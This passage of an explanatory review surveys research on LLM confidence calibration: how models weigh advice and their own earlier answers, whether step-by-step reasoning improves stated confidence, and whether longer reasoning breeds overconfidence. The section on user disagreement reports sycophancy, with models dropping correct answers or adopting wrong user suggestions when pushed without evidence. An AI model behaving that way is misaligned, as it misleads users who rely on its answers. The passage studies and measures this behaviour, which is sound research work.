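| None | +0.001 | +0.210 |
| Agrees | +0.051 | +0.090 |
| Disagrees | −0.300 | +0.086 |

When Gemma received no advice and could not see its first answer, it was almost perfectly calibrated. Showing it that answer added no information but made it overconfident by 21 points. It also made Gemma less likely to change its answer. Across all types of advice, Gemma did so 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden.

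Gemma also gave too much weight to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice changed it only about 1.1 times as much. Advice from an adviser with 50% accuracy should never change Gemma's answer, but Gemma switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above 0.77. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, those thresholds were 0.92 and 0.96, when they should have been 0.60 and 0.70.

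These two errors have opposite effects on confidence, which helps explain how the same model can seem both stubborn and easily talked out of an answer. The right-hand column is more relevant to ordinary conversation, where earlier answers are visible to the model. After accounting for the boost in confidence from a visible first answer, opposing advice still carried about twice its proper weight in that column, but the boost was large enough to leave Gemma slightly overconfident.

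To check whether Gemma was simply copying its earlier answer, Kumaran and colleagues asked it to choose the even number from a pair, and sometimes showed it a wrong answer as its own. It changed 74.5% of these wrong answers but only 8.8% of its real ones, so it was still using the question to choose its answer. However, it kept about a quarter of the wrong answers. GPT-4o also favored its first answers and gave too much weight to disagreement.

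### When a user disagrees

Models aren't told how accurate a user is, and users often object without giving evidence. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested objections separately from any alternative answers that come with them. Small open models answered short factual questions, and a scripted user then asked again, agreed, objected, or supplied an answer. The models mostly followed the supplied answer, whether it was right or wrong. Asking again or agreeing almost never corrected a mistake, and an objection without an alternative made answers less stable but no better.

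Of 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B kept when asked again, asking more times fixed two and starting a new chat fixed none. Supplying the right answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing. "Are you sure?" is therefore a poor way to find errors of this kind, because the model rarely corrects them unless the user already knows the answer and supplies it.

Tran also tracked several measures of confidence through the same conversations, and on Qwen2.5-7B they moved in different directions. Stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when accuracy stayed level or rose after a correction. Token probability often rose. P(True) hardly moved unless the user pushed a wrong answer, and it fell by 0.85 on average when the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one. In those cases, the model seems to have repeated the user's answer while rating it as probably false. P(True) was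 good at ranking right answers above wrong ones both before and after the user's message, so this fall looks like a useful warning.

A single message from the user lowered ECE for stated confidence but raised it for token probability. The improvement in stated confidence means little, because anything that lowers an overconfident figure, relevant or not, brings it closer to accuracy. The improvement also occurred mostly in Qwen2.5-7B.

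Researchers call excessive agreement with users sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026), four open models abandoned right answers between 17% and 74% of the time when users pushed back without evidence. Yet the models also gave good evidence less weight when it came from a user. They corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers when the researchers supplied real evidence, but only 40% to 56% when the same evidence appeared as the user's own claim.

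Sycophancy may not show up in calibration scores. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), training a model to agree with users raised its expected calibration error by only 0.006, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

More recent models also differ widely in how readily they adopt a user's suggestion. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two Claude and two GPT-5.6 models on difficult multiple-choice questions. Each model received a wrong suggestion on half the questions, which it had first answered correctly, and the right answer on the other half, which it had first got wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 21%. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, such as a textbook or an expert, Sonnet 5's rate rose to 98% and Opus 5's to 27%.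 Instructions to resist the user's opinions also made models less likely to follow reliable sources.

Shapira and colleagues argue that models are sycophantic largely because they give a user's claim too much weight as evidence, and only partly because they try to please the user. In support, they found that a user's false claim had about the same effect even when the model was told that only an independent grader would see its answer.

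The experiment recorded changes in answers but not in confidence, so it can't show which model was closer to rational. A model that is 99% sure should keep its answer when an adviser who is right 90% of the time disagrees, while one that is 60% sure should switch. Opus 5 may have switched too rarely, or it may have started out more confident. Higher initial confidence would justify keeping its answers only if that confidence was well calibrated.

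## Does reasoning step by step before answering improve calibration?

Reasoning step by step before answering usually makes a model's stated confidence better calibrated, at least for reasoning models on questions they have a fair chance of answering. The gains are smaller or absent on obscure facts, and some gains occur only because the models get more answers right.

A chain of thought could improve calibration by giving the model evidence about its own answer. If a model answers "Saturn" to the planet question immediately, it has little evidence on which to base its stated confidence. If it first writes out the length of each planet's day, the text may show that Jupiter's (about 9.9 hours) and Saturn's (about 10.6) are close. Even if one figure is wrong and the model still answers "Saturn", the text now includes Jupiter as a strong alternative, which is a reason to state less than 95%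 confidence. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) compares this with sampling. Drawing many answers uses extra computation to explore what else the model might say, and a long chain of thought may do the same within one response.

### Six reasoning models and their counterparts

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six open reasoning models with ordinary assistants from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters. The models answered factual questions from TriviaQA and NonambigQA, and questions from the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two academic tests, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA.

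The prompt told each model to reason to an answer, assess its confidence in that answer, and then choose one of ten phrases, from "almost no chance" (0–10%) to "almost certain" (90–100%). Reasoning models assessed their confidence unprompted in only 4 of the 100 reasoning chains that the researchers inspected, so the researchers inserted a sentence to start the assessment. Most users would not do this.

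The reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset. The three exceptions appear to be GLM-Z1 on the mathematics questions of both academic tests and EXAONE-Deep on the other subjects in SuperGPQA. In all three, the Brier score improved but AUROC fell. The table shows three of the pairs on the factual questions, with the ordinary model's result first.

| Test | Models | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
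|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| TriviaQA | GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 81.4% → 82.4% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 |
| TriviaQA | EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 71.5% → 68.7% | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 |
| NonambigQA | Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | 51.7% → 49.1% | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| NonambigQA | GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 64.0% → 57.0% | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
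| NonambigQA | EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 51.1% → 45.2% | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 |

In four of the six rows, the reasoning model was less accurate but better calibrated. On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1's accuracy was 7 percentage points lower than GLM-4's, and its ECE was also lower. If both models were overconfident throughout, GLM-Z1's average confidence must have been lower by more than 7 points, at about 78% compared with about 89% for GLM-4.

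Reasoning models also differ from ordinary ones in their training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Qwen3 allows a closer comparison because the same model can run with thinking on or off. When Yoon and colleagues asked it to express its confidence as a phrase, without the percentage ranges, thinking lowered its expected calibration error from 0.169 to 0.079 on TriviaQA and from 0.370 to 0.246 on NonambigQA.

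Calibration error was still large on NonambigQA, where the models got about half the questions right. One reason is that the reasoning models rarely gave a confidence below 55%, so they rarely marked an answer as probably wrong.

### Cutting the reasoning short

If reasoning supplies the evidence, confidence should improve as the chain gets longer. Yoon and colleagues tested this by cutting each chain at 10% intervals, from 0% to its full length. At each cut they added text that ended the reasoning and made the model give its answer and confidence. They used the two factual datasets because accuracy there changes little when the reasoning stops early, which makes changes in confidence easier to see.

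The reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as they reasoned. On NonambigQA, each additional tenth of the reasoning lowered EXAONE-Deep's ECE by about 0.016 and raised its AUROC by about 0.024. Its accuracy rose by only 0.002 per tenth, so most of the improvement must have come from better confidence estimates. On TriviaQA, GLM-Z1's ECE also fell by about 0.016 per tenth, but its accuracy rose by 0.009, which could explain about half of that drop. Qwen3 was a partial exception because its ECE showed no reliable trend.

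Ordinary models did not improve. On NonambigQA, their Brier scores were best with no reasoning and worse by the end of the chain. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found something similar for token probability in a pilot with 300 school math problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's ECE rose from step to step while its average confidence hardly moved. A chain of thought is therefore not enough by itself to improve calibration, and the kind of reasoning seems to matter.

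### Which parts of the reasoning help

To find out which parts of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning affect its calibration, Yoon and colleagues removed different parts and asked the model for its answer and confidence again. In one version, they left out the explicit reflection on confidence. For two others, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite the reasoning. One rewrite removed hedges such as "maybe" and "I think". The other removed backtracking and exploration of alternatives, leaving only the steps that led directly to the final answer.

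| Reasoning supplied | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No reflection on confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No hedges | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No exploration or backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

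Most of the benefit came from reasoning about the question, and explicit reflection on confidence made little difference, so the inserted sentence is less of a concern. Without exploration and backtracking, the model was about as badly calibrated on TriviaQA as with no reasoning, although its accuracy stayed the same.

The straight-path version overstates the effect of exploration because its instructions also told GPT-4.1 to remove hedges. It is fairer to compare it with the version that lost only its hedges. On TriviaQA, removing exploration as well raised ECE from 0.109 to 0.161 and lowered AUROC from 0.837 to 0.734. The straight-path version also kept only material that supports the final answer, and a one-sided case would make most readers more confident in an answer even if it were wrong.

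Removing hedges worsened calibration but improved ranking. On TriviaQA, the model then gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%. Answers at 95% were generally right and those at 65% were generally wrong, so confidence separated right from wrong answers well, even though 65% was too high. The hedges seem to have usefully lowered confidence on average without identifying which answers were doubtful.

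Later work partly supports this. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined the reasoning of 15 models and found that self-correction was associated with correct answers, more strongly in thinking models than in ordinary ones. Acknowledging uncertainty, however, did not predict correctness in thinking models. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) argues that the confidence stated by vision-language models, which answer questions about images, does not depend on the path their reasoning takes. One of its tests cuts off the reasoning just before or just after a phrase such as "Wait" and has the model state its confidence in the same final answer each time. Yoon and colleagues' account may therefore not extend to these models.

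Ordinary models can also benefit from exploring alternatives as they reason, without special training. Yoon and colleagues put three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning in the prompts of three ordinary models. On TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.135 to 0.091 for Qwen2.5, from 0.150 to 0.029 for GLM-4 and from 0.118 to 0.096 for EXAONE-3.5. AUROC rose by between 0.07 and 0.17, and accuracy changed by no more than two points. However, the examples came from TriviaQA, and NonambigQA is a similar test, so the experiment provides little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of question.

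### Reasoning problems and obscure facts

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of training a reasoning model. Distillation fine-tunes a model on long chains of thought from a stronger one, and reinforcement learning rewards it for right answers. In the table of ECE below, R1-Distill-Qwen is Qwen2.5-32B after distillation, and Skywork-OR1 is R1-Distill-Qwen after further training with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are much larger, and differ from each other in more than reinforcement learning.

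| Test | Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen | Skywork-OR1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.752 | 0.240 | 0.183 | 0.570 | 0.136 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 0.411 | 0.217 | 0.174 | 0.354 | 0.082 |
| SuperGPQA | 0.446 | 0.352 | 0.298 | 0.427 | 0.160 |
| LiveBench (logic puzzles) | 0.472 | 0.152 | 0.074 | 0.389 | 0.081 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.624 | 0.515 | 0.324 |
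| FreshQA (current facts) | 0.438 | 0.483 | 0.442 | 0.356 | 0.299 |

On the four reasoning tests, distillation improved calibration and reinforcement learning improved it further. Some of the gain from reinforcement learning carried over to new subjects. Skywork-OR1's reinforcement learning was on mathematics, but its ECE also fell on science and logic. Transfer was weaker for a 14-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on code. Its ECE fell from 0.342 to 0.222 on AIME but only from 0.386 to 0.378 on SuperGPQA.

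This is consistent with the earlier argument that rewarding right answers produces overconfidence, because that argument concerns the probability that a model gives a particular answer. A percentage written after the answer is a separate output, and a reward for correctness alone does not push it up or down.

On factual questions, distillation made calibration worse, and reinforcement learning only restored it to about its original level. The smaller reasoning models also largely stopped abstaining. Across SimpleQA and FreshQA, Qwen2.5-32B left 2,492 questions unattempted, compared with 76 for R1-Distill-Qwen and 63 for Skywork-OR1. On the questions that only the reasoning models attempted, R1-Distill-Qwen got 3.7% right with an ECE of 0.717, which implies an average stated confidence of about 75%.

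DeepSeek-R1 also attempted far more questions than DeepSeek-V3 (leaving 81 unattempted against 480), but it was better calibrated on the ones both attempted, with an ECE of 0.317 against 0.496. However, Zeng and colleagues cite an OpenAI comparison in which the reasoning model o1 declined to answer more often than GPT-4o. In *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test with unanswerable questions about videos, thinking improved one model's ability to recognize such questions by 4 to 13 percentage points and weakened another's, probably because the models learned to reason in different ways.

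### Why the two studies disagree about facts

Both studies compared Qwen2.5-32B with the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen on factual questions. Yoon and colleagues found that the reasoning model was much better calibrated, while Zeng and colleagues found that it was somewhat worse.

One difference is that SimpleQA is much harder. R1-Distill-Qwen answered only 7% of its questions correctly, compared with 73% on TriviaQA. Exploring alternatives can reveal uncertainty if the model has partly learned the answer, but if it has never learned the fact, more reasoning may only produce more plausible guesses.

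The other difference is how the models were asked to state their confidence. Zeng and colleagues asked for a percentage, while Yoon and colleagues asked for one of ten phrases. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a bare probability instead in a supplementary test, R1-Distill-Qwen lost nearly all of its calibration advantage over Qwen2.5. Its ECE was 0.184 against 0.195 on TriviaQA, and slightly worse on NonambigQA (0.380 against 0.374). Its confidence was still better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.806 against 0.735 on TriviaQA. The improvement in ranking therefore seems more robust to the format than the improvement in calibration, at least for this pair of models.

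The timing of the confidence request can matter just as much. When Zeng and colleagues asked for confidence in a separate second turn, Qwen2.5-32B's ECE on AIME fell from 0.752 to 0.289 without reasoning training. The same change raised DeepSeek-R1's ECE on SimpleQA from 0.324 to 0.551.

### Better confidence or just better answers?

Reasoning often raises accuracy, and higher accuracy lowers the ECE of an overconfident model even if its confidence doesn't change. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how much this affects comparisons between models. Suppose two models always state 90% confidence, but one gets 80% of answers right and the other 60%. Their ECEs are 0.10 and 0.30, even though they assign confidence in the same way.

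One of their corrections reweights the more accurate model's answers so that its accuracy matches the other's. In the example, each right answer counts as 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 and each wrong one as 0.40/0.20 = 2. Both models then have an ECE of 0.30. A second correction keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong.

Yang and colleagues applied these corrections to Qwen3 and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, with thinking on and off or at different levels. For stated confidence, the corrections often reversed which setting looked better calibrated, in up to 60% of cases with reweighting and up to 50% with shared outcomes.

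These reversals do not show that thinking harmed calibration in the ordinary sense, because reweighting can penalize justified confidence. If the first model in the example always stated 80% and the second always 60%, both would be perfectly calibrated, but after reweighting the first would appear overconfident by 20 points. The reversals do suggest that much of the raw gain came from getting more answers right rather than from lower confidence in the wrong ones.

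The AIME results from Zeng and colleagues include a case of each kind. Distillation raised accuracy from 10% to 66%. If the models were overconfident throughout, average confidence also rose, from about 85% to 90%, so the fall in ECE came entirely from better answers. Reinforcement learning then lowered accuracy to 51%, but average confidence fell by more, to about 70%, and AUROC rose from 0.813 to 0.928, so the confidence itself clearly improved. The NonambigQA results, where accuracy fell and calibration improved, also suggest an improvement in the confidence itself.

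### Newer models and other measures of confidence

The two 2025 studies used open models from early that year, most of them mid-sized. Most newer results also show that reasoning improves the calibration of stated confidence, but the size of the benefit depends on the model. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), which had models grade students' answers, the thinking version of an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model beat the ordinary version on chemistry explanations, with an accuracy of 77.5% against 71.7% and an ECE of 0.142 against 0.197. But changing GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning level shifted its ECE by at most 0.009. In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5 did worse at low reasoning effort.

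Reasoning affects token probability differently from stated confidence. A model's reasoning has usually settled on an answer before the model writes it, so the answer token has a high probability whether or not the reasoning was sound. Kumaran gives a similar explanation for why token probability was less reliable in reasoning models than in ordinary ones. Stated confidence ranked answers better than token probability in four of seven tests with reasoning models. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning in vision-language models usually worsened the calibration of token probability but improved the calibration of output consistency in all 16 settings compared.

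Researchers can instead measure how concentrated the next-token probabilities are along the whole chain. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this for four versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The first is the ordinary assistant, and the other three were trained further from it on the same mathematics problems. One of these was distilled from a stronger model's chains of thought. Another was trained with on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and a stronger model supplies a target for each token. The last was trained with reinforcement learning.

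Their measure can show ranking ability but not calibration, because it is not a probability. The table gives its AUROC for predicting, before any reasoning, whether the model would solve a problem. The last two columns compare the accuracy of a majority vote over all sampled solutions with that of a vote among the most confident tenth.

| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Vote over all | Vote over most confident 10% |
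|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Distillation | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |

Before reasoning, the model trained by reinforcement learning tended to be more confident on problems it would fail than on those it would solve. After reasoning, it was the only one of the four versions whose confidence clearly helped to identify right answers. Li and colleagues found that its confidence became informative once the model had committed to an approach. After on-policy distillation, confidence was useful early in the chain of reasoning, but later it was sometimes higher for wrong solutions than for right ones. Two of the four tests have only 30 problems each, so the exact AUROCs are uncertain, but the contrast between the versions is large.

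Other work on token-based confidence also finds most of the useful information late in the chain. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) found that confidence rises more along correct chains, and levels off or falls towards the end of wrong ones. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that signs of whether the answer is right are concentrated near the end. This may be partly because early and late confidence measure different things. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains models to state both, treats confidence before reasoning as an estimate of whether the model can solve the question, and confidence afterwards as an estimate of whether this particular answer is right.

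## Does longer reasoning make models overconfident?

Longer reasoning often makes a model state higher confidence, so its effect on calibration depends largely on whether accuracy rises too. Overconfidence usually shrinks on problems that extra reasoning helps to solve, but it can grow on questions about obscure facts, where more reasoning rarely supplies the answer. The titles or abstracts of several papers attribute overconfidence to long reasoning, but the papers' results are more mixed.

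### Turning up the effort

Mei and colleagues asked four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 to answer five sets of questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The models typically stated confidence above 85%, even when they were wrong. The researchers also compared low, medium and high reasoning effort for o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI offers these levels as a setting. For Claude, the researchers estimated how many tokens each level corresponds to and used that as its thinking budget.

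Averaged over the two models, the effect of more effort differed between tests:

- On GPQA (graduate science), accuracy rose by 10.8% from low to high effort, and ECE fell by 5.5%.
- On StrategyQA (questions that take several implicit steps), neither changed much.
- On SimpleQA (obscure facts), accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by much more.

According to the abstract, reasoning models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning, but average calibration across all the tests improved. The GPQA result shows how confidence can rise while calibration improves. If both figures are percentage points and the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence rose by about five points, or half as much as their accuracy did. On SimpleQA, confidence rose with little gain in accuracy.

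The main evidence for growing overconfidence comes from questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. From low to high effort, ECE on these questions rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. But accuracy on these questions is zero by construction, so ECE equals average confidence, and any rise in confidence increases it.

Even a perfectly calibrated model could show this pattern. Suppose a model cannot tell which of 100 questions are harder. At low effort it gets 50 right and states 50% confidence on each, and at high effort it gets 60 right and states 60% on each. It is calibrated both times, but its ECE on the 40 questions it gets wrong both times rises from 0.50 to 0.60. This effect can't explain the SimpleQA result, where accuracy hardly changed, so some of the added confidence was probably unjustified. Mei and colleagues point to a similar finding in people,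 who tend to become more confident when they have longer to think, even if their answer stays the same.

Across the five tests, the correlation between ECE and accuracy was −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, close to −1 for DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, and −0.69 for Claude. A model that states 90% confidence on every question, and is never more than 90% accurate on any test, has an ECE of 0.90 minus its accuracy, which gives a correlation of exactly −1. A model whose confidence changes only half as much as its accuracy can produce the same correlation, so these figures show that confidence adjusts too little, but not by how much. Each correlation is also based on only five tests.

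### Asking a model to criticize its reasoning

If long reasoning makes a model overconfident, having it review that reasoning in a new session might help. Mei and colleagues gave the same model the question, reasoning and answer in a new session and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They tried a neutral prompt, a prompt to identify flaws in the reasoning, and a version of the second prompt that hid the model's original stated confidence.

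The neutral prompt made the average ECE of o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet marginally worse, while the two critical prompts improved it, most of all on SimpleQA. The critical prompts improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude more overconfident, and the share of its answers at 90% to 95% confidence nearly doubled.

On one GPQA chemistry question, for example, o3-mini chose a wrong option with 95% confidence, kept that figure after the neutral prompt and lowered it to 75% when asked for flaws. Claude chose a different wrong option with 90% confidence and raised it to 95% after each of the three prompts, responding every time that the chemistry was sound.

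Asking o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 for flaws may have improved their calibration by lowering their confidence in every answer, right or wrong, rather than by helping them find their mistakes. A general drop in confidence would be enough to reduce the ECE of an overconfident model. It could also explain why the prompt that hid the earlier confidence made average ECE slightly worse on StrategyQA, where accuracy was higher. AUROC would help separate the two explanations, but the study measured only calibration error.

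### Guessing how confident scientists are

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports a more consistently negative effect, but for a different task. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) labels many of the findings in its reports with low, medium, high or very high confidence. Lacombe et al. removed the label from 300 of these statements and asked models to guess it.

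In this study, a model is "overconfident" if it overestimates the scientists' confidence, which is different from being overconfident in its own answer. A model might predict "high" when the label was "medium" while giving that prediction only a 40% chance of being right, and the test would not record the 40%.

The researchers varied the thinking budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0 to 24,576 tokens. Accuracy rose from 41.7% without thinking to 45.0% with a budget of up to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the largest budget. With 300 statements, the margin of error on each figure is nearly six points, so the early gain could be chance, though the later fall is harder to dismiss. Between 0 and 384 tokens, the model's overestimate of the scientists' confidence grew from 6% to 21.3%. When the model guessed how strongly an international cancer agency had classified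 substances as causes of cancer, reasoning raised the overestimate from 15.6% to 35.6% and lowered accuracy from 66.9% to 62.4%.

Web search helped far more than longer reasoning, raising the accuracy of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on the climate labels from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to information may matter more than depth of reasoning. That is plausible, but the IPCC prints each label in parentheses after the statement, so the model may have looked up the answers.

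The study therefore shows that more thinking can make a model overestimate how settled a scientific claim is. This matters to someone who asks a chatbot how strong the evidence is, but we can infer little from it about calibration in the sense of matching confidence to the model's own success rate.

### Forty-seven trap questions

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) proposes that a model commits to an answer early in its reasoning and then writes text that supports it. Each further step would make the reasoning look more coherent, and so raise the model's confidence, without making the answer more likely to be right.

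The study tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small assistant, on 47 questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. One question asks whether all C are A, given that all A are B and all B are C. Four prompts asked for different amounts of reasoning, from an immediate answer to a full solution that explores several approaches and checks the work. The model then rated its confidence from 0 to 1. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

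| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Overconfidence | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 49.3 points | 95.4% |
| Light | 73.2% | 24.9 points | 98.1% |
| Medium | 65.3% | 33.6 points | 98.9% |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 24.5 points | 98.4% |

Heavy reasoning halved overconfidence, contrary to the claim in the paper's subtitle that reasoning budgets induce it. This happened because accuracy improved a great deal, while confidence was already so high that it could hardly rise. Medium reasoning did worse than light, which fits the idea of early commitment, but the sample is too small to rely on that difference.

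The paper bases its main claim on ECE values of 0.044, 0.104, 0.050 and 0.015 for the four levels. These values cannot be right if they describe the same answers as the table, because ECE is never smaller than the overall gap between average confidence and accuracy. With heavy reasoning, ECE must be at least 0.245.

Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge other weaknesses. Only 42% of the responses contained both an answer and a confidence that they could score. An unsure model may be more likely to give an unusable reply, so the remaining answers may overstate its confidence. They tested a 70-billion-parameter model only without reasoning, so the study can't show whether the pattern changes with size. They also used instructions to control the amount of reasoning but did not vary the wording.

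### Why the final token looks certain

Long reasoning distorts token probability much more than it distorts stated confidence, because the chain of thought usually determines the answer before the model writes it. If the reasoning on the planet question ends with the conclusion that Saturn has the shortest day, the final "Saturn" might have a probability of 0.99 whether or not the reasoning is right.

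Before the model writes anything, its overall chance of answering Jupiter is

P(Jupiter | question) = Σ P(chain | question) × P(Jupiter | question, chain),

summed over all the chains it might write. Reading the token probability after one chain gives only the last factor for that chain, which is close to 1 for whichever planet the chain settled on. Sampling several chains and counting the answers estimates the whole sum. If seven out of ten chains lead to Jupiter and three to Saturn, output consistency is 0.70, although the final token has a probability near 0.99 in every one of them.

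*The Cost of Reasoning* tested this on four models that answer questions about images. Reasoning worsened the calibration of token probability in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test, while output consistency improved in all 16. The paper also measured a form of P(True) by asking the model whether its answer was correct and recording the probability of "yes". With reasoning on, the model also reasoned before making this judgment. The table below shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, with the figure without reasoning first. Accuracy is for single answers, and the last three columns show ECE.

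| Test | Accuracy | Token probability | P(True) | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 79.3% → 76.2% | 0.061 → 0.170 | 0.198 → 0.260 | 0.143 → 0.103 |
| OK-VQA (outside knowledge) | 55.9% → 52.1% | 0.199 → 0.270 | 0.330 → 0.382 | 0.227 → 0.217 |
| MMMU-Pro (expert questions) | 38.1% → 46.0% | 0.485 → 0.525 | 0.528 → 0.384 | 0.528 → 0.336 |
| MathVista (mathematics) | 63.6% → 70.4% | 0.214 → 0.224 | 0.326 → 0.233 | 0.242 → 0.135 |

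For this model, P(True) became better calibrated on the two tests where reasoning raised accuracy and worse calibrated on the two where reasoning lowered it. Calibration improved for all four models on MMMU-Pro and MathVista and worsened for all four on OK-VQA, where reasoning made each model less accurate.

To check whether the written answer had inflated the token probability, the researchers masked every mention of it in the reasoning and remeasured the probability of the same final answer. They scored how well token probability ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. On 3,900 OK-VQA questions, the score was 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. Masking the answer raised it to 0.475, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. The result was less clear on MathVista, where random masking did a lot of damage by itself, perhaps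 because it removed steps the solution needed.

Longer reasoning chains went with lower confidence on every measure once the researchers controlled for whether the answers were right, so length was not the cause of the overconfidence. Confidence was probably lower because models write more about harder questions. Token probability rose with the number of times the answer appeared in the chain, even when the answer was wrong.

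### Can a model predict its answer before it reasons?

Long reasoning can also harm calibration when confidence is measured by output consistency. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that base models are calibrated because pretraining removes any miscalibration that is easy to correct. Their explanation also implies that a chain of thought can break this calibration.

To correct overconfidence in an answer, the model has to make that answer less likely. If it answers immediately, it only has to lower the probability of a word such as "Jupiter". If it reasons first, perhaps starting with "Let's compare the planets", the correction is much harder, because at every token the model has to adjust its probabilities according to how likely each continuation is to end at "Jupiter".

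Nakkiran and colleagues proved that the correction takes only a simple calculation if the model has those running probabilities. They therefore expect a base model to be calibrated when it can predict, from the question alone, how often it will arrive at each answer, even if it can't identify the right one. This prediction is easy for a simple factual question but usually not for a hard mathematics problem, because the model reasons to reach an answer that it could not have given immediately. The theory then gives no reason to expect calibration, though it doesn't prove that calibration must fail.

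In experiments on school and competition mathematics, writing a chain of thought made well-calibrated base models underconfident. On the school problems, the most common of 50 sampled answers was almost always right, yet many samples disagreed with it. If 30 of the 50 agree, confidence is 0.60, while the majority answer's accuracy is close to 1. A user who sampled only one answer to such a problem would still get a wrong one 40% of the time.

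A further experiment tested the prediction condition directly. The researchers added a small set of trainable weights to Qwen2.5 base models and trained them to state immediately how often the model would reach each final answer. In the chain-of-thought setting, this meant skipping the reasoning. The better the models learned this, the better calibrated they were. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a developer could use it to anticipate poor calibration on new, ungraded questions.

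This seems to conflict with the image tests, in which reasoning improved the calibration of output consistency every time. The difference may come from how well calibrated the models were before reasoning. The image models were assistants that started with large calibration errors, probably because they repeatedly gave the same wrong answers. If reasoning varies the answers more, or makes the majority answer right more often, it will bring an overconfident model closer to calibration and push a calibrated one into underconfidence. Difficulty also matters. After reasoning, assistants in the study by Nakkiran and colleagues were underconfident on school mathematics but overconfident on the harder competition problems.

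### What determines the effect

Neither the theory nor the masking experiment covers stated confidence, the only kind most users can see. A useful starting point is to compare the change in stated confidence with the change in accuracy. On both the trap questions and GPQA, accuracy rose more than confidence did, and overconfidence fell.

Two studies of numerical estimates suggest that the effect of longer reasoning on calibration varies between tasks. Both asked models for a range that should contain the true value with a given probability, such as 95%. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), which tests forecasts, more reasoning effort generally improved calibration, although GPT-5.1 gained little. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro still gave ranges that were too narrow at every probability requested. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), the models' 95% ranges contained the true value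 only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort level. More effort produced wider ranges, but across the models it did not significantly change how often the ranges contained the true value.

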